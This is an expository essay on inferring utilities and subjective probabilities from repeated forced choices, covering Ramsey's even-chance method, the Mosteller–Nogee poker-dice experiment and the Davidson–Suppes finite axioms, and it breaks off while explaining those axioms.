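# Measuring utilities and subjective probabilities from noisy forced choices

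## What is measured, and why repeated choices differ

Utility measurement is the attempt to infer from someone's choices how much each possible outcome is worth to them. Frank Ramsey sketched a method for it in 1926, psychologists and economists began trying such methods in the laboratory around 1950, and since 2025 researchers have put similar questions to language models. Typically, a chooser repeatedly chooses between two options, and the researcher looks for a set of numbers that would account for the choices.

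The researcher infers two kinds of numbers from choices, rather than asking the chooser to report them. The *utility* of an outcome represents how much it is worth to the chooser. The *subjective probability* of an event is the weight it carries in the chooser's decisions, which may differ from its objective chance.

### Gambles and expected utility

A *gamble* gives one outcome if an event happens and another if it does not. A *sure option* gives the same outcome whatever happens. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) gives the example of a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In one, the subject wins 5 cents on heads and loses 10 cents on tails; in the other, the subject wins 16 cents on heads and loses 22 cents on tails. The subject has to take one of them and cannot answer "indifferent", so the question is a *forced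 choice*.

The standard theory is that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Write u(x) for the utility of an outcome x, and s(E) for the subjective probability of an event E. A gamble that gives x if E happens and y if it does not then has

expected utility = s(E) × u(x) + (1 − s(E)) × u(y)

and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher total. Suppose that every cent is worth the same to the subject and that he treats the coin as fair. The first gamble comes to ½ × 5 − ½ × 10 = −2.5 and the second to ½ × 16 − ½ × 22 = −3, so he takes the first. If he gives heads a probability of 0.6 instead, the totals are −1 and +0.8, and he takes the second.

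The theory requires only that he choose as if he did this sum, not that he do it in his head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as the orthodox *normative* theory, an account of how a rational agent's preferences should fit together. Measurement requires the theory to be roughly true of what people actually do, which is a different claim and more likely to be false. Ramsey thought that the theory could not fit all the facts and called it a useful approximation, as Bradley (2004) notes in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*. He still had to assume it, as has nearly everyone since, because utilities cannot be inferred from choices without some formula linking the two.

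### What the numbers mean

Davidson and his co-authors imagine a researcher who uses someone's choices to assign utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four outcomes A, B, C and D. Doubling each number and adding ten gives 10, 12, 14 and 16, which fit the same choices equally well. For example, the person might choose between C for sure and a gamble on a fair coin that yields D on heads and A on tails. The gamble is worth 1.5 and C is worth 2 on the old numbers, and they are worth 13 and 14 on the new ones, so the person takes C either way. The same holds for every other pair of options. Because the two probabilities in a gamble add up to one, multiplying all utilities by a positive number *a* and adding *b* turns each expected utility EU into *a* × EU + *b*, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. No list of choices could therefore be evidence for one set of numbers over the other.

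A statement about utility is therefore meaningful only if it is true on both sets or false on both. "The step from A to B is as large as the step from C to D" is meaningful, because both steps are 1 on the first set and 2 on the second. So is "the step from A to C is twice the step from C to D". But "D is worth three times as much as B" is not, because D and B are 3 and 1 on the first set but 16 and 12 on the second. Nor is "A is worth nothing". Temperature in degrees Celsius works the same way. A rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five, but a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. A scale with an arbitrary zero and unit but meaningful ratios of differences is called an *interval scale*. Because each chooser's zero and unit are arbitrary, a utility of 3 for one person cannot be equated with a utility of 3 for another.

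Narens (1981) defines the kinds of scale by the rescalings that each permits. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a positive number. An interval scale also allows adding a constant. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the ranking. The utilities 0, 1, 4 and 9 rank the four outcomes just as 0, 1, 2 and 3 do, so on an ordinal scale the two sets are equally good. But they predict different choices between C and the coin gamble between D and A. With utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gamble is worth 1.5 and C is worth 2, so the chooser should take C. With 0, 1, 4 and 9, the gamble is worth 4.5 and C only 4, so the chooser should take the gamble. Gambles are used because choices among sure options would normally reveal only a ranking.

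Davidson and colleagues insist that assigning 0, 1, 2 and 3 to A, B, C and D does not make the scale an interval scale. The equality of the steps is so far an assumption, but an experimenter can check its consequences. If the step from A to B equals the step from C to D, then a fair-coin gamble between A and D should be exactly as good as one between B and C, since both have an expected utility of 1.5. If the chooser clearly prefers one of these gambles, it is hard to say what the original numbers measured.

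### One equation, two unknowns

In each of these examples, the researcher already knew how likely the chooser thought heads was. Usually the researcher does not know this, which makes utilities harder to measure. A gamble's appeal depends on the probability of each outcome times its utility, and a choice shows only how the gambles' totals compare. Bradley calls this the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire.

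Consider a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Someone finds the ticket exactly as good as $40 for sure. The zero and unit of utility are free, so set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The indifference then reduces to

s(heads) = u($40)

which is one equation with two unknowns. A cautious chooser satisfies it with both sides at 0.5: she treats the coin as fair, but the first $40 is worth as much to her as the next $60. A pessimistic chooser satisfies it with both sides at 0.4: every dollar is worth the same to him, but he doubts that heads will come up. Offer them any other sure sum in place of the $40 and they will still answer alike, both taking the ticket over less and the cash over more.

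More questions help only if they reuse the same outcomes and events. Suppose $16 has a utility of 0.25 for the cautious chooser and $64 has a utility of 0.75. Each of the two choosers then finds the following sure sums just as good as the corresponding bets.

| Bet on the same coin | Cautious chooser | Pessimistic chooser |
|---|---|---|
| $100 on heads, $0 on tails | $40 | $40 |
| $40 on heads, $0 on tails | $16 | $16 |
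| $100 on heads, $40 on tails | $64 | $64 |
| $64 on heads, $16 on tails | $40 | $35.20 |

The first three answers cannot separate the two, because each of the first three bets introduces a new sum of money whose utility is unknown. The fourth bet uses only sums from the earlier bets, so its answer does separate them. Ramsey's own method was shorter. He first looked for an event that the chooser treats as having a probability of exactly one half, then used it to measure the utilities.

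Another approach is to make an assumption about either the probabilities or the utilities. One can assume that subjective probability equals objective chance and attribute all of the chooser's caution to utility, or assume that utility is linear in money and attribute the same caution to distorted probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms of the 1940s made expected utility standard in economics, took probabilities as given. Davidson and his co-authors saw no more reason, without evidence, to accept one assumption than the other. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) go further and call the identification of subjective with objective probability "almost certainly not justified empirically". The linearity assumption also cannot be applied when the outcomes are not sums of money.

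If both assumptions held, people would always take the option with the higher average payout, except when they made a mistake. In the first laboratory measurement of utility, which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published in 1951, no subject took that option every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems that at least one assumption is false, because occasional mistakes could produce the same result.

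### The same question, different answers

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, start from the observation that a person offered the same two options twice does not always choose the same one, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. This inconsistency is more than an occasional mistake. Theories at the time could not account for it because they derived utility from a fixed pattern of preference and indifference.

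One remedy is to replace the fixed pattern with a *choice probability*. Write P(a,b) for the probability that the chooser picks a when offered a and b. Under forced choice, P(a,b) and P(b,a) sum to one. Indifference can then be defined by behaviour, since the chooser counts as indifferent between a and b if P(a,b) = ½. Mosteller and Nogee used this convention, and Davidson and Suppes cite it against economists who objected that no behaviour could define indifference. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, state the accompanying assumption that, over many repetitions under identical conditions, a person picks the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time, and picks each option half the time when indifferent.

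The convention gives experimenters a practical way to find a point of indifference. If someone takes $30 over the coin ticket once in ten offers, $40 five times in ten and $50 nine times in ten, then $40 is the sum to put into the equation. But experimenters can observe only how often a person chooses each option, and must estimate the probability from that. Even if P(a,b) is exactly ½, the person will choose a at least six times in ten with probability 0.38. It takes about 400 repetitions for the gap between a true probability of 0.55 and one of 0.5 to reach two standard errors, and this optimistically assumes that the person answers each time without remembering earlier answers.

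A frequency also doesn't show why the answers vary. If someone picks a over b in 15 rounds out of 20, at least three explanations fit the data.

- She always prefers a, but she is so distracted that half her answers are random. This is a slip, if an extreme case of one.
- The two options are nearly equal in value to her and a has a slight edge, so that small fluctuations in attention or judgement tip the balance now and then. This is a close call.
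- She preferred a for fifteen rounds and then came to prefer b, without a single error. This is a changed preference.

The total of 15 is the same in all three cases, so a researcher who keeps only the total cannot tell them apart. Slips also occur on easy questions, where one option is plainly better. Close calls become rarer when the experimenter improves one of the options. A lasting change of preference produces a run of one answer followed by a run of the other. If the preference shifts back and forth from round to round, however, there are no such runs, and a researcher cannot distinguish this case from a close call using a single pair of options. Later models of choice error differ largely in how they describe this kind of variation.

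How a researcher handles inconsistent choices depends on how they explain them. If they attribute the inconsistency to slips, they can keep the theory as a standard of rationality and count every deviation as the subject's error, which is the first of five responses that Davidson and Marschak list. A researcher who thinks the subject's preferences changed may suspect that the two questions were never the same. In Davidson and Marschak's example, a dollar now and a dollar ten minutes from now are different outcomes, even if the experimenter has recorded both as "one dollar". The remaining responses suit choices between options that the subject values almost equally. The researcher can treat every reversal as indifference, define preference by choice frequencies, or build choice probabilities into the axioms themselves, as Davidson and Marschak did.

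Recent evidence suggests that answers do not vary around a constant level. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), 308 people chose from each of fifteen sets of gambles five times, making 75 decisions without feedback. By the last round, 57.5 per cent of them made choices that fitted a single strict ranking of the gambles, nearly twice as many as in the first round, and people had also become faster. They may have become less careless, or they may have found out what they wanted, and the rise in consistency does not by itself show which.

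### What forced choice hides

An indifferent person in a forced-choice experiment still has to press one of the two buttons, and her choice is recorded as if it were a preference. Repeating the choice is meant to reveal her indifference by showing that she presses each button about half the time, but she loses nothing either way and may press the left one every time. The frequencies would then show a perfect preference where there is none. Swapping the positions of the options detects that habit, but not one such as "when in doubt, take the gamble with the smaller possible loss". A better check is to add a cent to the option she keeps passing over. If she was indifferent, the cent should be enough to make her choose it.

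If the cent doesn't change her choice, she may have a real preference, or she may be unable to compare the two options, which forced choice also hides. Dohmen and Gerasimou let their subjects avoid or put off a decision at a small expected cost. Few did so, and mostly on the harder questions. This is mildly reassuring about forced choice, but the experiment had no forced version for comparison, and three earlier studies they cite found free choices significantly more consistent than forced ones.

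A person who is indifferent between two options may choose differently each time. Davidson and Marschak warned, however, that reading every reversal as indifference would mean finding indifference nearly everywhere. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested a stricter version of the idea, in which a single ranking, with ties allowed, must account for all 75 of a person's decisions. About a quarter of the subjects passed, and about half of those needed at least one tie between different gambles. Indifference therefore explains some reversals that would otherwise look like confusion, but no single ranking, even with ties, accounted for all the decisions of the other three quarters.

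## From Ramsey's proposal to the first laboratory measurement, 1926 to 1951

Ramsey wanted to measure belief, and he needed utility to do it. He wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926 but did not publish it (*Frank Ramsey*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In it he rejects the idea that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling, since people often feel practically nothing about the beliefs they hold most firmly. He proposes instead that the degree of a belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. He compares this with electric current, which physicists measured by its effect on a magnetic needle when they could only guess at its nature.

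One of Ramsey's examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 10 units of utility more to him than reaching the wrong one, and the longest walk he would accept reduces his utility by 2 units. At that distance, the loss from walking equals the expected loss from not asking, so (1 − p) × 10 = 2, where p is his degree of belief that his road is right. This gives p = 0.8.

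This calculation requires the utilities 10 and 2 to be known already. The traditional method avoided this by offering a person money bets and finding the worst odds they would accept. Ramsey thought this method "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. Small stakes reduce the first difficulty, but people may not bother to think about a small bet.

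### Ramsey's method

Ramsey begins with an *ethically neutral* proposition, meaning one whose truth or falsity does not matter to the chooser for its own sake. "The coin will land heads" is usually ethically neutral, but "My team will win" may not be, because a supporter might want $100 more as a consolation after a defeat than as a bonus after a victory. She could then prefer to bet against her team even if she thought both results equally likely.

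Among the neutral propositions, the experimenter looks for one that the chooser believes to degree one half, which makes it an even-chance event. Take again the cautious chooser, for whom the first $40 is worth as much as the next $60. She prefers $100 to nothing, but does not mind whether a bet pays the $100 on heads or on tails. If s is her subjective probability of heads, then

s × u($100) + (1 − s) × u($0) = s × u($0) + (1 − s) × u($100)

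which simplifies to (2s − 1) × (u($100) − u($0)) = 0. The second factor is not zero, because she prefers $100 to nothing, so s must be ½. The pessimistic chooser, who gives heads only 0.4, would want the $100 on tails. The experimenter can therefore tell the two apart before knowing the utility of any sum between $0 and $100.

The even-chance event now serves to compare differences in utility. Suppose that the chooser is indifferent between a gamble that gives A on heads and D on tails and one that gives B on heads and C on tails. Then

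½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C), and so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

The probabilities cancel, leaving a statement about utilities alone. B and C can be the same outcome, so the cautious chooser's indifference between $40 and the coin bet on $100 means that the step in utility from $0 to $40 equals the step from $40 to $100. Her other answers put $16 halfway between $0 and $40 in utility, and $64 halfway between $40 and $100, so $16, $40 and $64 have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. More halvings would make the scale as fine as the experimenter likes.

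With the utilities in hand, the experimenter can measure the probability of any event E. Let b be a better outcome and w a worse one, and find an outcome m that the chooser finds exactly as good as a bet paying b if E happens and w if it does not. Then u(m) = u(w) + p(E) × (u(b) − u(w)), which gives

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Suppose the event is rain tomorrow, and the cautious chooser finds $16 for sure as good as a bet that pays $64 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Her subjective probability of rain is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. A second bet can check this. If it pays $100 for rain and $16 for a dry day, she should find it as good as $40 for sure, because (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) is also one third. Using dollar amounts instead of utilities in the formula would give 0.25 for the first bet and about 0.29 for the second. The choice of zero and unit for the utility scale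 does not affect the result, since the formula is a ratio of differences.

Ramsey supplied axioms under which all this works, including the assumptions that an even-chance event exists, that equality of differences is transitive, and that every pair of outcomes has another exactly halfway between them. He left the mathematics unfinished, and compared working it out to calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the resulting theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers one that does not need ethically neutral propositions. The halfway assumption alone requires infinitely many outcomes. In 1956, Davidson and Suppes replaced it with axioms that need only finitely many outcomes.

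### A chooser who is sensitive to risk

Every step above assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility, and there is good evidence that many people do not. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, uses a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities satisfy both.

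One explanation is that people are sensitive to risk itself, apart from any effect of the declining marginal value of money. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility represents this sensitivity with a function r that turns the probability of getting the better outcome into a *decision weight*. A bet that pays b if E happens and w otherwise is then worth u(w) + r(p(E)) × (u(b) − u(w)). Ramsey's ratio therefore gives r(p(E)), which depends on both belief and attitude to risk.

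Neth illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who both value every cent equally and both think a coin is fair. Alice will pay 50 cents for a bet that wins a dollar on heads. Bob dislikes risk and will pay only 10 cents. Ramsey's formula correctly gives Alice's probability of heads as 0.5, but it gives Bob's as 0.1.

The figure of 0.1 depends on having already established that Bob values every cent equally. If Bob's utilities had instead been measured by Ramsey's halving procedure, 10 cents would have been halfway between nothing and a dollar, and the probability of heads would have come out at exactly one half. The error would then have been in the utilities, where more questions could reveal it. The procedure would put 1 cent halfway between nothing and 10 cents, and 19 cents halfway between 10 cents and a dollar. A coin bet between 1 cent and 19 cents should then be worth 10 cents to Bob, but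 he would pay only 1 + 0.1 × 18 = 2.8 cents. Ramsey's method assumes expected utility, but an experimenter can also use it to detect some violations of that assumption by asking more questions than the scale needs.

Neth also finds that part of the method still works. If Bob doesn't mind whether the dollar is on heads or on tails, the two sides must have equal decision weights, and since r always rises with probability, they must be equally probable. This comparison has no sure option for a risk-averse chooser to prefer. The experimenter can use events of known subjective probability to map out r, then use it to convert decision weights back into probabilities. Bob's weight for an even chance is 0.1, so if he would also pay 10 cents for a dollar bet on rain, he must think rain has an even chance too. This repair still requires Bob's true utilities. Neth assumes they have already been measured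 and points to a different indifference condition that could be used to measure them.

A weaker assumption lets us measure belief without utilities. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, starts from Savage's idea that people put the better prize on the event they think more likely. If someone would rather win the prize on rain than on snow, she thinks rain at least as likely as snow. People can choose this way even if their other choices are quite irrational. In one experiment Neth cites, most subjects preferred a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and an 85 per cent chance of $96 to one with a 5 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 90 per cent chance of $96. The second is at least as likely as the first to pay any given amount or more, so even Buchak's theory forbids preferring the first. Neth sees no reason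 to conclude that such people lack subjective probabilities.

This approach also helps with a more practical objection. Ramsey's formula needs an outcome m that exactly balances the bet, and he gave no general way to find one, so the method "falls short of an algorithm", as Neth (2019) puts it. This hardly matters with money, because an experimenter can raise or lower the sure sum a cent at a time. But nobody can adjust a job offer until it lies exactly between two others, and Neth (2023) imagines a chooser who distinguishes only two outcomes, good and bad. There may be no m for her, but she can still say which events she would rather have the good outcome depend on. Suppose she regards 100 lottery tickets as equally likely to win. If she would rather bet on rain than on 33 of the tickets, but would rather bet on 34 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.33 and 0.34. The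 method now requires a rich set of events instead of a rich set of outcomes, which is easier to arrange because the experimenter can add more tickets. However, it measures only her probabilities, not the utilities of other outcomes.

### Probabilities as given or derived

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead used such lotteries to measure utilities from known probabilities. Their gambles came with stated probabilities, which the chooser was supposed to understand and accept, so only the utilities were unknown. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (Moscati, 2016) gives an example in which someone finds $600 for sure as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of $500 and a 0.6 chance of $1,000. If u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, the utility of $600 is 0.6.

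The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage saw in 1948 how to test such numbers. Suppose the same person finds $1,000 for sure as good as a 0.2 chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise. Then u($10,000) must be 5, so a 0.12 chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise should have a utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, the same as $600 for sure. If she clearly prefers either the gamble or the $600, something in the theory is wrong.

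Taking probabilities as given avoids the problem of separating them from utilities but does not solve it. If the person in Moscati's example reacts to a stated chance of 0.6 as if it were 0.5, the utility of $600 on her scale is 0.5, but the experimenter records it as 0.6 and so attributes her distortion of probability to how she values money. As Davidson and colleagues note, von Neumann and Morgenstern did remark that the axioms could include probability alongside utility.

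In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived both utilities and subjective probabilities from preferences, without any stated chances. He treats each option, which he calls an *act*, as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and places his axioms on the chooser's preferences among all such acts. Preferences between bets with the same two prizes rank events by likelihood. To turn this ranking into numbers, Savage assumes that the chooser can divide the states into ever smaller events, for example by adding more coin tosses. Exactly one set of probabilities then fits the ranking, and utilities follow from preferences among the remaining acts. But the axioms apply to an infinite set of acts, and an experimenter can ask about only a few.

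### Choice frequencies before utility

These theories did not allow for inconsistent answers, but psychologists had been dealing with them for decades. The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone showed subjects pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, and asked which was brighter. He observed in 1927 that a comparative judgement "is not fixed. It fluctuates". As Moscati recounts, Thurstone made use of the fluctuation by counting a light as the brighter one if the subject called it brighter more than half the time.

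Thurstone also tried to measure economic preferences, in an experiment published in 1931, but his subject chose among imaginary goods. Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis objected in 1942 that answers to hypothetical questions were unsatisfactory evidence. Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, carried out the first utility experiment, which combined Thurstone's use of choice frequencies with real money. Mosteller had worked with Friedman, Savage and Wallis during the war, and by 1948 he was measuring visual illusions and pain with Harvard psychologists and teaching a course on psychometric methods. He discussed the experiment's design in letters to Friedman and Savage.

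### Poker dice at Harvard

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) reported on 14 people who completed the experiment: nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Moscati counts a tenth undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic to yield a utility curve. Adams (1954) reports in *A Survey of Bernoullian Utilities and Applications* that one subject left before the end, and this may be the same student. The sessions ran from February to May 1949. Each subject received a dollar at the start of every hour and gambled with it. Subjects saw each bet in groups of four or five, but each decided for himself.

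The bets used poker dice. A card showed a sum of money and a hand, such as 66431 (a pair of sixes). A subject who accepted the bet rolled five dice. If he beat the hand, for example with three of a kind, he won the sum, and if not he lost 5 cents. If he refused, he neither won nor lost money. Mosteller and Nogee told subjects the odds, and a card in front of them showed whether each offer was better or worse than a fair bet. For each hand, Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds fixed and varied the sum, because they thought people were more familiar with money than with probabilities.

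The experimenters presented each hand many times with each of several sums. Adams describes how they plotted the percentage of times a subject accepted against the sum offered, and drew a rising S-shaped curve through the points. They took the sum at which the curve crossed 50 per cent as the subject's point of indifference. If he accepted a hand two times in ten at 30 cents and seven times in ten at 40 cents, a straight line between the two points would put his point of indifference at 36 cents.

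To turn this into a utility, let p be the probability of *losing* the bet and x the sum at which the subject is indifferent. Refusing is then worth as much as accepting:

u(0) = p × u(−5¢) + (1 − p) × u(x).

Two utilities are free, and Mosteller and Nogee set u(0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1. The equation becomes 0 = −p + (1 − p) × u(x), so

u(x) = p / (1 − p).

The utility on the left is thus the odds against winning, which the dice determine before anyone makes a choice. The experiment finds the sum of money with this utility for each subject. Seven hands gave seven such sums, so each subject's curve had nine points, including the two arbitrary ones.

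| Chance of beating the hand | Utility assigned to the indifference sum | Indifference sum if every cent is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 66.67% | 0.5 | 2.5¢ |
| 49.75% | 1 | 5¢ |
| 33.22% | 2 | 10¢ |
| 16.67% | 5 | 25¢ |
| 8.95% | 10 | 51¢ |
| 4.71% | 20 | $1.01 |
| 0.98% | 101 | $5.07 |

### Curves and predictions

Students tended to have concave curves, on which each extra cent adds less utility than the one before. A typical student would therefore need a prize of more than 25 cents to be indifferent between taking and refusing a bet on the one-in-six hand. The guardsmen tended to have convex curves and would take that bet for a prize of less than 25 cents. The Harvard Crimson article *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs* reported Mosteller's explanation that a dollar meant more to the guardsmen, who would play against the odds when the prize became interesting. The most a subject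 won in one session was $16. The man who followed the odds most carefully won the least, which Mosteller attributed to the experiment being short.

Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets. In a "doublet" the subject rolled against two hands at once. Beating only the weaker hand won one sum, beating both won a larger one, and beating neither lost 5 cents. Suppose that he has a one-in-six chance of beating both hands and a one-in-three chance of beating at least the weaker, and that his curve gives the two prizes utilities of 5 and 1. The bet is worth

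1/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3,

which is more than zero, so he should accept. In a smaller number of trials subjects chose between two bets instead of accepting or refusing one.

Moscati quotes Mosteller and Nogee's verdict that the doublet predictions "are not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". They were only modestly better than predictions from expected winnings in money. Adams finds even that advantage unsurprising, because those predictions used the same straight utility line for everybody, while Mosteller and Nogee had fitted a separate curve to each subject.

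Perfect prediction was impossible because the subjects' choices varied. The acceptance curves rose gradually, so a subject might accept a bet somewhat above his indifference point only seven times in ten. The theory predicts that he will accept it every time, so even with the correct utility curve, its predictions for that bet would be right only 70 per cent of the time. A low success rate could therefore mean that the utility curve was wrong or that the subject was close to indifference, and a raw count of correct predictions does not distinguish the two.

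Adams raises two further doubts about what the curves describe. Mosteller and Nogee set the zero of utility at whatever money the subject had at the time of each bet, so they assumed that winning 25 cents was worth the same to a man who was ahead as to one who was nearly broke. They also treated each bet as a separate decision, though subjects knew longer-term strategies, such as avoiding long shots when short of funds. Mosteller and Nogee observed, however, that subjects did not follow these strategies in play.

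### Three criticisms

Davidson and colleagues wanted to improve on this experiment and found three faults in its formal design. First, it never systematically tested whether the numbers formed an interval scale. They grant that subjects might not have shown regular points of indifference. But once a subject has such a point, the formula assigns it a utility whether or not he maximises expected utility. Seven hands yield seven equations for seven unknown points, which leaves no equation to check the result. Bob would also have produced an orderly curve, and only further bets among the same sums could have shown that it misdescribed him. The doublets might have provided this check, but Mosteller and Nogee did not specify exactly which predictions they had tested.

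Davidson and his co-authors also objected that almost every choice was between a gamble and a sure option. A subject who enjoys playing, or finds it tedious to sit out, gets some utility from accepting a gamble apart from the money. Suppose that playing gives him 0.2 units of utility, on a scale where losing 5 cents has a utility of −1. If p is the probability of losing, he is indifferent when 0.2 − p + (1 − p) × u(x) = 0. On the one-in-six hand, the sum that makes him indifferent has a true utility of 3.8, but the experimenter records 5. On the near-even hand, the true utility is about 0.6, but the experimenter records 1. The error is 0.2 / (1 − p), so it grows as winning becomes less likely and exceeds 20 units on the hardest hand. A choice between two gambles largely removes the problem, because the subject plays whichever he takes. Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Model for the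 Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, later treated this utility as something to measure in its own right.

The remaining criticism is that Mosteller and Nogee assumed each subject's subjective probability equalled the objective chance. Take a guardsman who is indifferent to a bet on the one-in-six hand when the prize is 20 cents instead of the fair 25. Under their assumption, 20 cents has a utility of 5 for him, and his utility curve bends upwards. But suppose every cent is worth the same to him, so that 20 cents has a utility of 4. If s is his subjective probability of winning, his indifference means that 4s = 1 − s, so s is 0.2 instead of 0.167. Under this second interpretation, he is slightly optimistic about long shots and his utility curve is straight.

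Other evidence made it plausible that the guardsmen were optimistic about their chances of winning. Psychologists who studied betting in the late 1940s had already reported that bettors overvalue small chances. *Weak Experimental Verification of the Expected Utility Hypothesis* (1971) recounts that the economist Menahem Yaari argued in 1965, from his own experiments, that optimism about unlikely wins explains the acceptance of unfair bets better than rising marginal utility does. The students and guardsmen may therefore have differed in how they treated the odds, in how they valued money, or in both. Mosteller and Nogee themselves pointed out that one could assume utility is linear in money and compute subjective probabilities from the same data.

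Mosteller and Nogee cited Ramsey several times, but they did not use the step in his method that would have helped them most, which was to use the subject's own choices to find an even-chance event before measuring anything else. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes began their own experiment at Stanford with that step.

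## The finite axioms of Davidson and Suppes, 1956

Ramsey's axioms need infinitely many outcomes, and Savage's need infinitely many events. Davidson and Suppes objected that an experimenter would need an infinite number of choices to verify such theories, and "no one can ever compare an infinite list of alternatives". Physicists also work with infinite sets, such as the instants in an interval of time, but their measurements are accurate enough to make the idealisation seem safe. In 1956, by contrast, it was still an open question whether anyone could measure utility at all.

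The axioms that Suppes and Muriel Winet published in 1955 also had this problem. Suppes (1969) reprinted them in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, with a note that a set of six items cannot satisfy them. Even the classical theories of weighing need infinitely many objects, which Scott and Suppes (1958) called embarrassing in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*.

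Davidson and Suppes kept Ramsey's order of work, which starts from an even-chance event, but departed from him in three ways.

- The set of outcomes is finite.
- The outcomes are equally spaced in utility.
- The chooser never has to choose between a sure option and a gamble.

Leaving out sure options deals with the liking for gambling that may have distorted Mosteller and Nogee's results. If gambling itself adds or subtracts a fixed amount of utility, that amount appears on both sides of a choice between two gambles and cancels. Davidson and Suppes did not think attitudes to gambling are this simple. If someone enjoys a gamble more when the stakes are higher, for instance, the extra utility differs between the two gambles and does not cancel.

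The resulting theory is weaker than its predecessors. Anyone who satisfies Ramsey's axioms, or those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, also satisfies these, but the reverse does not hold.

### Two gambles on one event

In every question in the theory, the chooser picks one of two gambles on the same event E, with outcomes a, b, c and d.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E happens | a | c |
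| E does not happen | b | d |

Davidson and Suppes write a, b M(E) c, d when the chooser is indifferent between the two options. If she maximises expected utility, then

s(E) × u(a) + (1 − s(E)) × u(b) = s(E) × u(c) + (1 − s(E)) × u(d),

which rearranges to

s(E) × [u(a) − u(c)] = (1 − s(E)) × [u(d) − u(b)].

The left side is what she gains by taking option 1 instead of option 2 if E happens, weighted by the probability of E. The right side is what she loses by that choice if E does not happen.

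For an even-chance event, written E*, a, b M(E*) b, a holds for any two different outcomes. The two weights are equal and drop out, as in Ramsey's method, which leaves

u(a) − u(c) = u(d) − u(b).

Once the experimenter knows the utilities, an indifference about any other event E gives its probability:

s(E) = [u(d) − u(b)] / ([u(d) − u(b)] + [u(a) − u(c)]).

### The twelve axioms

A *finitistic rational choice structure* consists of a finite set of outcomes, a family of events that includes E*, the chooser's ranking of the outcomes, and her indifferences M, which together must satisfy twelve axioms. The cautious chooser from the earlier examples can illustrate the axioms. On her scale, $0, $16, $40, $64 and $100 had utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so these five sums are equally spaced for her. Multiplying the utilities by four gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

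Axiom 1 requires her to rank all the outcomes without ties. She can still be indifferent between two outcomes, because the experimenter can treat equally good outcomes as one. Axiom 2 makes E* an even-chance event.

Several axioms keep her indifferences consistent. Her indifference must not depend on which option comes first (Axiom 5), or on whether the experimenter describes the gambles in terms of E or of its opposite (Axiom 6). It must also be transitive (Axiom 7). If she is indifferent between two gambles, and one has the better outcome when E happens, the other must have the better outcome when E does not (Axiom 8). The exception is an event she gives a probability of zero, since she does not care what she would win if it happened. If an event is certain, only the outcomes it yields count (Axiom 3). Axiom 4 excludes sure options.

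Axiom 9 imposes the equal spacing. The step between any two outcomes that are neighbours in the ranking must equal the step between any other two neighbours. For the cautious chooser, the step from $0 to $16 equals the step from $40 to $64, so an even-chance gamble between $64 and $0 must be exactly as good as one between $40 and $16.

Axiom 10 makes her probabilities independent of the stakes. Suppose she is indifferent between the following gambles on tomorrow's weather.

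| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | $100 | $40 |
| Dry | $0 | $16 |

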